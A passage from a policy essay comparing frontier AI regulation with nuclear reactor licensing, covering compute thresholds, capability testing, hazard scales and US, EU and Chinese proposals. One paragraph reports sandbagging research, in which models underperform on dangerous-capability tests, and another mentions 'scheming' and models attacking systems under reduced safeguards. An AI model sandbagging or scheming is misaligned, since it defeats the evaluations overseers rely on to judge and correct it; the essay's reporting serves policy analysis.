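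That window closes sooner if the strongest models spread sooner, so OpenAI's version of resilience depends on some non-proliferation. Biological defences take even longer to build. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed extraordinarily fast, but they still reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and millions of people had caught the disease by then. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that delay without preparation leaves everyone exposed. But where defences take years to build, temporarily restricting a few models gives governments time to build them. Microsoft takes this combined position in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). It wants mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released, a debate on whether to put some capabilities off-limits, and investment in resilience.

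Object control also requires a rule about what the model contributes. The Frontier Act's definition of catastrophic risk, in the text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A developer would not be responsible if its model repeated a textbook. But the public source cannot be another foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose model, so a developer could not avoid responsibility because a rival's model already gives the same answers. The hard cases will involve models that assemble scattered facts or explain to a user why an experiment failed, because the facts may all be public even though no public source offers that help.

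### Training compute

A harm threshold, like the one in the Frontier Act or those in draft bills from Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute, describes the outcome legislators want to prevent. Officials also need a trigger, a measurable property for deciding which models to examine. Training compute has been the most common choice. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, and California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10^26.

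A developer can estimate the figure for a standard language model with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

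Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law doesn't apply. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the law applies. The model reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, but its abilities don't change noticeably at that point.

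For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N in the formula is the number used. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, so N is 32 billion.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
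|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Example B | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | No | No |

Kimi K2 has about as many parameters as Example A and was trained on slightly more data, but its training took about a thirtieth of the computation, which puts it below even the European threshold.

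Training compute has practical advantages as a trigger for regulation. A developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, a regulator can check it against chip and electricity records, and a compute threshold exempts nearly every small company and university. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination, but advise against using it alone to decide what protections a model needs.

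### How the compute trigger weakens

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about an eighth as much in two years, or 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well under the threshold. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall at a different rate.

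A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year, because chips improve and companies spend more on them. Officials could examine many ordinary models while missing a specialised and more dangerous one below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt more ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the opposite.

Thresholds based on training compute can also miss models made by distillation, in which a developer has a large model answer many questions and trains a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model acquires some of the larger one's ability, but a simple count of the computing used to train it leaves out what was used to train the larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 reasoning model, to improve small open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. One with 32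 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of its RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

Developers also improve models after the initial training, for example by having them attempt millions of problems and reinforcing the methods that work. California counts the computing used for this towards its threshold, but the basic formula misses much of it because it leaves out the computing needed to generate each attempt.

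Training thresholds do not count the computing a model uses when it answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the trillion-parameter model in the example performs about 10^15 operations to write a 500-token reply. If it first reasons through 100,000 tokens, it performs about 200 times as many and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. A customer can therefore get much better results from a model whose training compute has not changed.

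### Money spent

Some laws and bills use money as a trigger, alone or together with compute. California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, applies some duties to every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but reserves the heavier ones for companies with annual revenue over $500 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found a similar pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The federal Frontier Act would also place more duties on larger developers. "Very large" developers would have to hire an independent verifier, according to the Office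 of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

A developer's revenue is a good measure of whether it can afford to comply, but a much weaker measure of how dangerous its systems are. A company with billions in revenue can pay for a testing team that a university laboratory could not afford. However, a small company can download an open-weight model, remove its protections and release the result without earning anything.

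Triggers based on computing and on spending can be far apart. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs up to about 10^15 operations per second and might sustain 40 per cent of that during training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A company could pay for 14 such runs before spending $2 billion, the sum in the ATOMIC Act.

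### The ATOMIC Act

The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act* (2026) would put the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, in charge of the national laboratories' tests. Deseret News (2026) reported that the bill defines advanced AI by a threshold of 10^26 "floating-point operations per second". Reaching that rate would take about 100 billion H100 chips, so the threshold is presumably a total number of operations. Senate bill S. 2938, which would set up a broader Energy Department testing programme, uses 10^26 as a total.

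The two accounts also differ on which companies the ATOMIC Act covers. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs described them as developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reported that very heavy use of compute would also be enough on its own. A new company with a single $140 million training run would be covered only under the Deseret News account.

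The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" as any of five events. The first is that a model produces technical assistance that would probably help someone unlawfully make, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material. The second is that it produces "restricted data", the legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. The third is loss of control over nuclear weapons, materials or facilities, and the fourth is interference with such a system by terrorists or a foreign adversary. The fifth is "scheming" in connection with nuclear weapons or sites. AI researchers use that word for a model that pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate.

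This definition combines physical accidents with text that a model produces. The part on restricted data is the closest to existing nuclear law. Under the Atomic Energy Act, such information is secret from the moment it comes into being, even if it didn't come from a government file. A model could therefore produce restricted data by combining public facts, and the company's own staff might not recognise it. Scientists at the national laboratories have the clearances and knowledge to recognise it, which is a strong reason to have them run the tests.

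When Deseret News asked about dangerous models from smaller companies, Andrew Caprio, an aide to the bill's co-sponsor Celeste Maloy, replied that many of these models are trained on the output of larger ones. He predicted that testing the large models would effectively test the small ones too. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model trained this way may gain the larger model's knowledge of chemistry without its refusal to help with weapons, and companies such as DeepSeek also train large models of their own from scratch.

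An imprecise trigger is tolerable in the ATOMIC Act because the bill would require little of the companies it covers. They would give the laboratories access and technical information, and the Energy Department would report its findings to Congress after a year. Caprio said the bill was "not putting guardrails on" AI. Mistakes would have far more serious consequences if the same threshold decided whether a company could release its product.

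### Tested capability

A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a user through making a pathogen. It measures what legislators care about, and it can apply to distilled or unusually efficient models that took little computing to train. Its drawback is that nobody can fully test a model before it exists, whereas the NRC can judge a reactor's design before construction starts. Regulators can use test results to decide whether a developer may release a model, but they have to decide whether to allow its training based on compute, plans and forecasts from smaller models.

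Tests also need an agreed method. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that relies on evaluations for severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that many of the evaluation methods do not yet exist. It said that measures of loss of control and a profession of certified assessors are also missing, and it expects all of these to take several years to build. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department decide which models to cover after consulting developers and other experts, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

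Biology has the most developed tests, and their results depend on the task. Models do very well on written questions. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), which covers practical problems in virus laboratories, expert virologists answered 22 per cent of questions correctly within their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model answered 44 per cent. Models also appear to help people write plans. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) reported that people who used the model to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for people with only the internet.

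Laboratory work has produced much weaker evidence of danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

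The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the control group. The trial's pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. The results are also consistent with a modest benefit, and models have improved greatly since.

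Anthropic sets its own two capability thresholds, a lower one for help with existing chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. Two months later, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, had not crossed the higher one. Anthropic can treat a model as past a threshold without proof that it is. It first applied its stricter biological protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

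The company sells one underlying model in two forms. The general public gets Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2. How dangerous a single set of weights is therefore depends partly on who can use it and with what safeguards. Neither a compute count nor a capability test of the bare model measures these factors.

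### What such tests can miss

Small trials cannot rule out rare successes. Even if none of the roughly 77 novices in Hong's AI group had completed the core tasks, the result would only have excluded a true success rate above about 4 per cent. If a product has hundreds of millions of users, a much lower rate among the few who want to cause an epidemic could still be disastrous.

A trial with novices reveals little about how much a model could help a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill and may be closer to making a working weapon. Experiments on new weapons are even harder to design. Researchers cannot safely build the weapon to test a model's advice, so they have to rely on expert judgement and harmless substitutes.

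A test result applies to a model only as the testers used it. Users may later find better instructions, give the model laboratory software or let it work for days, and further training can give an open-weight model new abilities. Some models might also score below their real ability. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that researchers could train or instruct models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while performing normally on others. A developer with a product to release could exploit this, and a model that recognised a test might in principle do the same without instruction.

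In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold, but he doubted that threshold tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt supports a margin of safety, so that protections start before a test shows clear danger.

### An official hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper that began circulating on 17 November 2026, proposes ranking models by danger. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the government's standards institute, would draw it up with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. They would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Each level would require its own safeguards, which federal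 examiners inside the companies would check.

The paper argues for starting with a scale because the other rules depend on it. Regulators cannot set requirements, examiners cannot enforce them and courts have difficulty assigning liability while each company decides for itself what is dangerous. Anthropic loosely modelled its own safety levels on biosafety levels in 2023, so the main change is that the government would set the levels. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups had asked Senate leaders in September for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies.

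The proposal draws on two existing systems, the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The Energy Department sorts its facilities by how far the effects of a release could reach. A release could have significant consequences beyond the site in Category 1, significant consequences within the site in Category 2, and only local consequences in Category 3. Staff divide the quantity of each radioactive substance present by a published threshold for that substance, then add up the results. Biosafety levels increase with danger, from Level 1 for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill to Level 4 for deadly microbes that often have no vaccine or treatment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes the precautions for each level, and laboratories assess the risk of their own work.

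A useful rule for AI regulators is the Energy Department's practice of basing a facility's final hazard category on an unmitigated release, so the facility cannot lower its category by pointing to its safety equipment. The AI equivalent would be to test a model with its protections switched off and use the result to decide how strong those protections must be. Such testing needs secure premises, because models attacked another company's systems when OpenAI tested them with reduced safeguards.

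Biosafety levels depend on the work as well as the organism. A laboratory can handle blood samples containing HIV at Level 2 but needs Level 3 to grow the virus in industrial quantities. An AI scale could likewise give one model different levels depending on whether the developer hosts it behind safeguards, sells it to approved researchers or publishes its weights.

A single scale would not suit every hazard. A model may be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at biology, so it would need a separate rating for each. The measurements would also be much less certain than nuclear ones. The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that reliable methods will take several years, so a complete scale is unlikely within six months. The agencies could meet that deadline with provisional levels, using training compute to decide which models to test first and adding smaller models when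 there is evidence of a dangerous ability.

They would then have to revise the levels often. The Senate bill on Energy Department testing would let the department propose a new definition of advanced AI, but only Congress could put it into effect. That protects companies from sudden extensions of the law, but the threshold might stay out of date for years. Updates could be faster if Congress defined the categories of harm and let an agency set the test methods and levels, provided that the agency published them. Publication is also missing from the White House's own framework for reviewing models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had not released it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

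## Licensing the training and release of AI models

A reactor owner may not load fuel until the NRC has accepted evidence that the plant is safe, whereas most companies may sell a product until somebody shows that it is dangerous. American law does not require comparable permission to train or release a frontier model, although several proposals from 2026 would move towards such a requirement.

### How a company gets a reactor licence

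Traditionally, a company applies first for a construction permit and then, when the nuclear plant is largely built, for an operating licence. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for a single combined licence.

The core of the application is a safety analysis report, which describes the site, the design, possible accidents, and the equipment and staff that would limit them. The company also files an environmental report, emergency plans and evidence that it can pay for the project.

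NRC staff check that the application is complete, then review it chapter by chapter, send the company written questions and run some calculations of their own. They publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation report. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress established in 1957, examines the application separately and gives the Commission a written opinion. The Commission can ignore this advice, but the committee may notice something the staff missed.

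People who live nearby can challenge specific parts of the application at a hearing before NRC judges. Even if nobody objects, the Commission must hold a hearing before it grants a construction permit or combined licence, and the commissioners use it to question their staff's work.

An operating licence normally runs for 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. Its conditions include the maximum power level and the safety equipment that must be working whenever the reactor runs. Resident inspectors work at the plant full time. The owner may make minor changes without asking, but needs approval for any that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident.

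At every stage the applicant has to show "reasonable assurance" that the public will have adequate protection, so the plant does not run if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Estimating the chance of an accident

Reactor companies support their case partly with probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, work out what else would have to fail before the reactor core suffered damage, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once in 30 years, that all its backup generators fail on one such occasion in 1,000, and that the operators then fail to restore power in time in one case in ten:

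1/30 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 ≈ 3.3 × 10^-6 per year

This sequence would damage the core about once in 300,000 years. Analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can identify to get the plant's core damage frequency. The NRC's benchmark for that total is 1 in 10,000 per year. If the 94 American reactors each only just met this benchmark, the country could expect one damaged core about every 106 years.

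Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the analysts understand how the failures depend on one another. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full study of this kind. Reviewers appointed by the NRC concluded in 1978 that it greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a stuck valve let coolant escape and the operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk.

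By then, federal regulators had already approved the construction of all but two of the reactors that run today. They had relied mainly on engineering judgement, requiring each plant to withstand a fixed list of severe accidents, with wide safety margins and several barriers between the fuel and the public. Regulators can therefore license a hazardous technology before they can quantify its risk, although the Three Mile Island accident showed how much this approach could miss.

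### The cost of a review and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

NuScale, an Oregon company, applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small reactor design. Certification approves a design but does not allow anyone to build a plant. NRC staff accepted the application in March 2017 and finished their safety review in August 2020, almost three and a half years later. The formal rule certifying the design followed in January 2023. NuScale said preparing its application took more than $500 million and two million hours of work. A more powerful version needed a new review, and the NRC approved it in May 2025, less than two years after accepting that application.

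Congress told the NRC in 2024 to become more efficient and cut its fees for advanced reactors. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to limit its advisory committee to novel or noteworthy issues. The House passed six more bills in November 2026. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*, one bill would end hearings on uncontested applications, though affected people could still request a hearing. Another would let the advisory committee decline to review matters that are not novel and important for safety. The bills still need to pass the Senate.

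These reforms mostly remove checks that have become repetitive after decades of licensing similar plants. An AI regulator would have no such experience, so copying only the shortened procedure would be a mistake.

### The same steps for an AI model

Developers and governments already do something like several of the NRC's steps.

| Reactor licensing | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
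| Application | Registration, or notice of a planned release | An agency that can refuse |
| Safety analysis report | The developer's safety framework, risk reports and system card (the document published with a new model) | A standard of proof set by law |
| Staff review | Government testing, mostly voluntary | Enough expert staff and a right of access |
| Advisory committee | Private evaluators | Money that does not come from the developer |
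| Public hearing | None | A right for outsiders to challenge a release |
| Licence conditions | Safeguards and limits on who may use the model | Legal force |
| Resident inspectors | Incident reports and periodic audits | A permanent official presence |

The most serious gap is that there is no accepted way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each, but the bill provides no method for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

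Suppose a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year but could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It passes a cost-benefit test if the annual chance of that catastrophe is below 2 per cent. One competent evaluator might put the chance at 0.01 per cent and another at 5 per cent, with no record of past cases to settle the disagreement.

Reactor analysts have long records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. They can also compare their risk estimates with the record of past accidents. The world's power reactors have operated for a combined total of about 20,000 years, and at least five have suffered a major core melt (one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima). That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the NRC's benchmark, although Chernobyl's design could not have obtained an American licence. AI analysts have no comparable failure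 rates and no complete list of the ways a catastrophe could start. They also have to allow for attackers who change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

The FRONTIER Act's test is also weaker in principle than the nuclear one. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, only when it considers safety measures beyond that. Under the Act's test, a model could pose more danger to the public as long as it was also more useful.

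An AI regulator could start as reactor regulators did, with a fixed list of severe tests and a generous safety margin. It might require that expert teams be unable to extract weapons instructions from a model within a set number of hours, and that a second safeguard still work if the first breaks. These tests would give a pass or fail result, though not an estimate of the probability of harm.

### From disclosure to a full licence

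Four kinds of rule are often called AI licensing or oversight, and they have very different effects.

- Under a disclosure law, a developer must publish or report certain facts but decides for itself whether to release the model.
- Under mandatory testing, it must also submit the model for examination. A bad result does not stop the release unless another rule says so.
- With a blocking power, the government can stop a release, but officials have to act and supply the evidence.
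- Under a full licence, release is illegal until the regulator approves it, and the developer has to supply the evidence.

A blocking power and a licensing requirement may lead to the same decision on a plainly dangerous model. The difference matters when the tests are late, the agency is short of staff or nobody is sure what a result means. In those cases, the developer can release the model under a blocking power but has to wait under a licensing requirement.

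| Measure | Type | Who could stop a release | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Nobody in advance | In force since January 2026 |
| White House framework | Voluntary testing | Nobody, formally | Final since August 2026 but unpublished in October |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Disclosure and outside assessment, with an emergency blocking power | The Commerce Secretary | Introduced and sent to committee in July 2026 |
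| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Blocking power | The government, subject to court challenge | No text published by mid-September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluation with a blocking power | A federal judge | Offered to lawmakers by October 2026 |
| Cantwell's framework | Approval before release | An independent auditor | Principles published in October 2026, without bill text |

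None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Rules already in operation

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and notify California of serious incidents. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. But developers write their own frameworks, so a developer could set permissive standards, follow them and lawfully release a dangerous model.

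Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by letting companies design their own precautions while giving public bodies some means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The Carnegie report concedes that California still needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents.

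The White House framework stems from an executive order of June 2026. The White House finished it in August, CBS News (2026) reported. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies measure a model's cyber abilities against classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. Participating developers then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release the model to a first group of "trusted partners". The federation objects that one official both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It wants federally funded research centres to check the assessments.

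The government has sometimes gone well beyond a voluntary scheme. In June 2026 it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this de facto licensing. These interventions gave the public some of the protection of a licence, but no AI statute set out what the companies had to prove or how they could appeal. A written licensing law might therefore suit developers better than this informal approach.

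### The federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the bills. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To develop or operate a frontier model, a "large" developer, meaning one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to file an annual statement and pay a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mainly covers ownership and contact details, and the bill gives the Commerce Department no power to reject a developer because its model is unsafe.

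"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a private verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on the company's catastrophic risks, including those from models that only its staff use. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether it was adequate. An unfavourable opinion would not itself stop a release. The bill thus requires licences for verifiers but not for models, although the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action after the bill went to committee on 23 July.

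A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The later Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar focuses on the power to block a release and would also create a duty of care for developers. Stan reported that the negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

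Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block a deployment, whereas Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) sets out several ways to do this. One would let an agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. Another would require the agency to sue for a remedy, with provisional orders for emergencies.

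Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, independent evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report a dangerous model to the Commerce Department, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). To block the model, the department would have to convince a federal judge in Washington that it threatened at least $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. TechSpot mocked the implication that 49 deaths and $999 million would be acceptable. Any threshold excludes some harms just below it, and other laws would still apply to those. Nobody can forecast harm precisely enough to tell 49 deaths from 51, so the argument in court would be about whether a disaster was plausible at all.

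Requiring a judge's approval protects a developer from a hostile administration. But the government would carry the burden of proof while the developer held most of the evidence, and a generalist judge would have to resolve technical disputes that evaluators cannot yet settle. In reactor licensing, by contrast, courts usually review decisions that specialists have already made.

Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal comes closest to the nuclear model. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) calls for NIST to write standards and for no covered model to be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets them. The developer would have to wait, as under a licence, but for an auditor instead of the NRC. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported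 that her staff had left enforcement for later and that she was not part of the Thune talks. Her influence may soon grow, since she is the committee's senior Democrat and, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, Democrats won the Senate in November. The Sanders and Casar bill would go further by requiring federal approval.

### Europe and China

The European Union regulates general-purpose models without licensing them. All developers of these models have documentation and copyright duties, with some exemptions for open-weight models. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice send the Commission a safety report by the time they release such a model.

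These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model. The EU requires testing and can block models for more kinds of harm than Anthropic's draft covers, but developers do not need approval before release.

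Since 2023, China has required providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice this works much like a licence, but the assessment gives great weight to political content. The system shows that a government can review many models before release, but it is poor evidence that officials can judge catastrophic risk.

### Preemption of state safety laws

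Congress gave the federal government exclusive control over radiation safety at reactors, so states cannot add their own safety rules. States kept authority over matters such as electricity supply, and in 1983 the Supreme Court let California refuse new reactors on economic grounds. Exclusive federal control over reactor safety came with a complete licensing system, but Congress might override state AI laws while providing much less federal oversight.

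The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. For three years, that draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models but not laws on using them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

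The sponsors narrowed the bill's override of state law before introducing it in July, a change that Trahan's office said won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. The FRONTIER Act would now bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas, all tied to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. But the override no longer has a three-year limit, and the three areas cover most of SB 53. A court might have to decide whether "new" exempts existing laws. The override would also take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, so there might be a period when neither set of rules applies.

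Ted Cruz wants a federal standard to deal with what he calls a patchwork of state laws. Fifty different testing regimes would be a burden, but New York and Illinois have so far followed California's model. Anthropic would allow preemption only if the federal regime were at least as strong as its own proposal, and only for the functions Congress took over. ARI sets nearly the same conditions, partly in the same words. The coalition behind the September letter published by ARI (2026) wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed. The nuclear precedent supports the stricter conditions, because when Congress displaced state safety rules, it gave a federal regulator the power to refuse permission.

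### Objections to licensing

The most obvious drawback of licensing is delay. Developers replace their leading models several times a year, so most would be replaced before a review that took the NRC's new maximum of 18 months was finished. Regulators could reduce the delay by not fully reviewing every model. The NRC certifies a reactor design once for use at many sites, and owners can make minor changes without permission. An AI regulator could similarly approve a developer's testing methods and safeguards, then examine only models with significantly greater abilities or weaker protections. The FRONTIER Act already has a category for such changes, "substantial modification", which includes releasing a model's weights.

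Licensing also gets more blame for nuclear delays than it deserves. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, received their licence in 2012, four years after the company applied. Construction then lasted until 2023 for one reactor and 2024 for the other, and went far over budget. AI developers can copy a finished model at once, though, so a review would make up a much larger share of the total delay.

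A licence could also protect established companies. NuScale's application cost more than three times as much as the hypothetical $140 million training run in the earlier example, and a start-up could not easily afford that. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and Congress cut the rate for advanced reactors partly for this reason. The FRONTIER Act limits its most expensive duties to companies that have spent at least $10 billion. Critics often suspect that AI companies ask for licensing to keep rivals out. Sam Altman asked for it in 2023, but OpenAI's current proposal would give its evaluators no veto, and a company that wanted a barrier to entry would probably have included one.

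The nuclear record better supports the fear that industry will capture its regulator. In 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year to inspect it for cracks, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced the decision.

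AI evaluators would be more exposed to this pressure, because the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would allow developers to pay them directly. Anthropic recognises that companies may shop for a lenient evaluator and suggests public ratings, random assignment and a common fund. Combining random assignment with common funding would help most, because a developer could not choose its evaluator or threaten to stop paying it. ARI would have the government conduct evaluations at first, because no independent assurance market exists yet.

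Few people have the expertise to review AI models, whichever body does the reviewing. After contributing to the Carnegie report on SB 53, one person moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and another to the California office that receives incident reports. An agency will have to recruit from the companies it regulates, as the NRC does, and will need limits on staff who return to those companies.

Licensing rules also become outdated. The NRC wrote its requirements around water-cooled reactors, so companies with other designs have had to seek exemptions, and in 2019 Congress ordered a new framework for them. AI rules could become outdated much faster. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to review its framework requirements every year, but only allows it to raise the compute threshold. Congress should let the department lower the threshold as well, so that the law still covers capable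 models as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train them.

### Approval before training, internal use or release

The law requires permission to build a reactor as well as to operate it. The decision before construction matters because a regulator finds it hard to refuse a company that has already spent billions. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never entered commercial service because local and state officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. A combined construction and operating licence settles most such disputes before building starts.

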